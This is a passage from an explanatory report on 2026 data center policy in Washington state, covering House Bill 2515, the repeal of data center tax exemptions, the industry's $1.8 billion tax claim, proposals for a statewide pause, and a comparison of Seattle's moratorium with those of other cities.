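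House Bill 2515, introduced for the 2026 session by Representative Beth Doglio of Olympia, took the side of those who thought the existing protections were too weak. It had three main parts:

- **Cost.** Utilities would have to write rates or contracts that made large electricity users pay the full cost of serving them, including upgrades to the grid.
- **Curtailment.** Data centers would have to follow plans for cutting their power use when the grid was short.
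- **Reporting.** They would have to publish information about their energy and water use.

City Light's July policy has its own versions of the first two. The bill would have given similar protections to customers of other utilities, including any utility that might serve a project Seattle had refused.

The bill died in March without reaching a vote on the Senate floor, about a month before The Seattle Times reported the five projects. Sundberg attributes its failure to intense lobbying by companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Both belong to the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, which had argued that the bill would make Washington less competitive. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that new state legislation would now have to wait until 2027, which put pressure on local governments to act first. If the bill had passed, Seattle's council would have had one less reason to hurry,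 though the bill would not have stopped construction.

### Tax breaks and the $1.8 billion argument

The legislature did end one of the industry's tax breaks. Washington exempted qualifying data centers in most counties from sales tax on servers and power equipment. On 1 July 2026, Senate Bill 6231, sponsored by Senator Noel Frame of Seattle, ended the exemption for replacing or refurbishing old servers, according to Plautz (2026) in *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*.

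The state sales tax is 6.5 percent, according to the Washington Office of Financial Management, so an operator that replaces $100 million of servers now owes the state $6.5 million. Sundberg estimates the state's gain at around $50 million a year, which implies that operators would otherwise have bought about $770 million of replacement equipment a year tax-free.

Ferguson signed the bill even though Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, had urged him to veto it. Levi said data centers had generated $1.8 billion in state and local taxes in 2023 and that smaller incentives could put this revenue at risk.

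The $1.8 billion figure includes more than the taxes data centers pay themselves. According to MRSC, the workgroup's report uses it for what the industry contributed "directly and indirectly", after subtracting more than $118 million in tax exemptions. The indirect part would include taxes from suppliers and from workers' spending. The report also puts the industry's direct jobs at 8,990, a number from PwC's study for the Data Center Coalition, so the tax figure probably comes from that study too.

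Even if the $1.8 billion total is accurate, it doesn't show that the repeal was a mistake. The $50 million gain is slightly less than 3 percent of that total, so the repeal would lose money overall only if it drove away more than about 3 percent of the industry's tax contribution. That could happen, but Levi's figure covers all the industry's tax revenue, not just the share that depends on this exemption.

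His argument is probably stronger for new data centers than for existing ones. A company with a data center in Quincy has already paid for the land, wiring and cooling, so it has good reason to replace its servers there. A company that hasn't built yet can compare Washington with other states, and 37 states offered tax exemptions for data centers in 2025.

### Ferguson's plan

On 30 November 2026, Ferguson announced that his next budget would propose ending the exemption for new data centers as well, according to *Governor Ferguson announces plan to end data center tax breaks* (Washington Governor's Office, 2026). He estimated that the change would raise more than $25 million a year. Only a year earlier, the workgroup had drafted a recommendation to extend the exemption to more counties.

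Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition replied that ending the exemption could make it harder for the state to attract projects, which she said provide work for "tens of thousands" of people in the skilled trades (Santos, 2026, *Washington state sets its sights on data centers*). Construction is the industry's strongest argument on jobs, and this exemption covers some construction costs.

The size of the tax breaks is unclear. Front and Centered, the environmental justice group, found that companies had reported almost $200 million in tax breaks in 2025, while the two repeals together would bring in about $75 million a year. The governor's office did not answer Sundberg's question about the difference. Some of it could be local sales tax, which doesn't go to the state. Assuming an average local tax rate of 2 percent, local taxes would account for about $47 million of the $200 million,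 leaving a state share still about twice what the repeals are supposed to raise. Companies may also have bought more equipment than usual in 2025, or the state may expect them to buy less once they have to pay tax.

Doglio and Senator Victoria Hunt of Issaquah are preparing the regulations that would accompany the tax change. Like House Bill 2515, their proposals would make data centers pay for grid upgrades and report their energy and water use. They would also add clean energy requirements. Doglio told Santos that the new legislation would go further than the old bill, especially on reporting and transparency. One idea under discussion is a ban on nondisclosure agreements between developers and public agencies. In Seattle, such a ban could have let the public learn about the five projects from City Light instead of a newspaper.

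Ferguson said, "It's getting done this year." He and the lawmakers told Santos that data center operators had joined the discussions. Public opinion has given the operators a reason to take part, but the companies that opposed the last bill can still try to weaken this one. Doglio and Hunt had not finished writing it in early December, and the session starts on 11 January.

### The call for a statewide pause

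Ford (2026) reports in *More regulation, end tax breaks* that a coalition of more than 100 organizations wants Washington to stop all data center development. Sundberg reports that advocates are asking for a three-year pause. Ferguson has not endorsed a pause of any length.

A state moratorium would fix the main weakness of Seattle's, because developers could no longer avoid the pause by building in Tukwila. It would also give the state time to write rules before more companies gain vested rights.

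But vesting matters less for the kind of rules Ferguson has proposed. Requirements to pay the full cost of electricity or report water use don't depend on where a building stands, so the state could probably apply them to projects that have already vested. A pause is more useful when a government is still deciding whether and where to allow data centers.

A three-year statewide ban on new data centers of every size would also have bigger drawbacks than Seattle's pause. It would need exemptions for the smaller facilities that hospitals and emergency services use. It could push projects into Oregon or Idaho, where they would still compete for the Northwest's power and Washington would collect none of the property tax.

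Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide data center pause in April because it had no exemption for a $550 million project in a former mill town, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. New York has since passed a statewide moratorium, MRSC reports. Advocates of a pause in Washington state therefore have a precedent, though the Maine veto suggests that one popular project could decide the outcome.

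### Seattle compared with other places

Davis Wright Tremaine reported that by the spring of 2026, the research group Good Jobs First had counted more than 54 local moratoriums, and at least 12 states had considered bills for statewide ones. Many local pauses were short breaks for rewriting zoning rules. National surveys, including Gallup's in March, suggest why they were popular. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71 percent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, and 63 percent thought it unlikely to produce economic gains that benefit everyone. In the November elections, dozens of communities approved new limits on data centers, and voters elected many candidates who supported restricting their growth, according to Santos.

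The details of these measures vary a lot.

| Place and date (2026) | What prompted it | What it covers | Length | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 9 June | Five requests for up to 369 MW | Over 20 MVA | One year | Operating data centers adding up to 20 MVA |
| Denver, 18 May | A data center campus next to homes | New data centers | One year | Telecommunications facilities and projects with permits |
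| Minneapolis, May | Council wanted time to study impacts and zoning | New, reopened or expanded data centers | Until 21 November 2026 | Downtown data centers under 350,000 square feet |
| Montgomery County, Maryland, summer | Concern about power demand, bills and the environment | 25 MW or more | 18 months | Smaller data centers |
| Monterey Park, California, early June | Residents voted on a ballot initiative | Data center development | Permanent | None reported |

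Denver's pause had a more immediate effect on construction than Seattle's. Residents of the Globeville and Elyria-Swansea neighborhoods had spent about a year fighting a project by the company CoreSite, Denver7 reported. CoreSite could finish the building it had started, but the pause blocked two more on the same campus, according to Bhakta (2026) in *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*. Whether a project was exempt depended on its permits, Oladimeji (2026) explained in *Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on Data Centers*. In Seattle, two large projects were exempt because their developers had already filed plans.

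Minneapolis set its main limit by floor area and location, according to Daily Planet DC (2026). That spares downtown data centers that connect networks, but floor area is a poor guide to electricity use. A building well under 350,000 square feet that is densely packed with computing equipment could need more power than a much larger old one.

Montgomery County's limit is close to Seattle's, but the county counts the combined demand of "a facility or group of facilities", according to S&P Global (2026). A developer there would have trouble avoiding the pause by dividing a 54 MW project among three smaller buildings, a gap that Seattle left open. Seattle could copy the county's wording in its permanent rules.

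Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, adopted a permanent ban on data centers without pausing them first. Its voters approved what was believed to be the country's first successful ballot initiative of this kind, according to CoStar's *Amazon’s hometown set to become biggest city to ban data center development*.

### Was Seattle the first or the largest?

Denver and Minneapolis both acted in May, before Seattle, although South Seattle Emerald called Seattle the first major city to pause data centers. KIRO 7 called it the largest city in the country to do so. CoStar also called it the biggest, in an article that acknowledged the earlier action in Denver and Minneapolis.

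The city council in Charlotte, North Carolina, approved a 150-day pause on 8 June that took effect immediately, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Charlotte is larger than Seattle, with about 940,000 residents compared with about 780,000. Reporters covering Seattle's vote on 9 June could understandably have missed a vote in another state the night before.

Of the cities compared here, Seattle may have been the largest to have adopted a pause of at least a year when its council voted. In August, Indianapolis, a larger city with about 890,000 residents, paused new data centers through the end of 2027. Its City-County Council voted 23 to 1 on 10 August and a development commission gave final approval nine days later, according to Mirror Indy (2026). In May, the council had only passed a resolution asking for a pause, although the headline of Axios' *The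 City-County Council passed a data center moratorium. Here's what's next* (2026) might suggest that Indianapolis had acted before Seattle.
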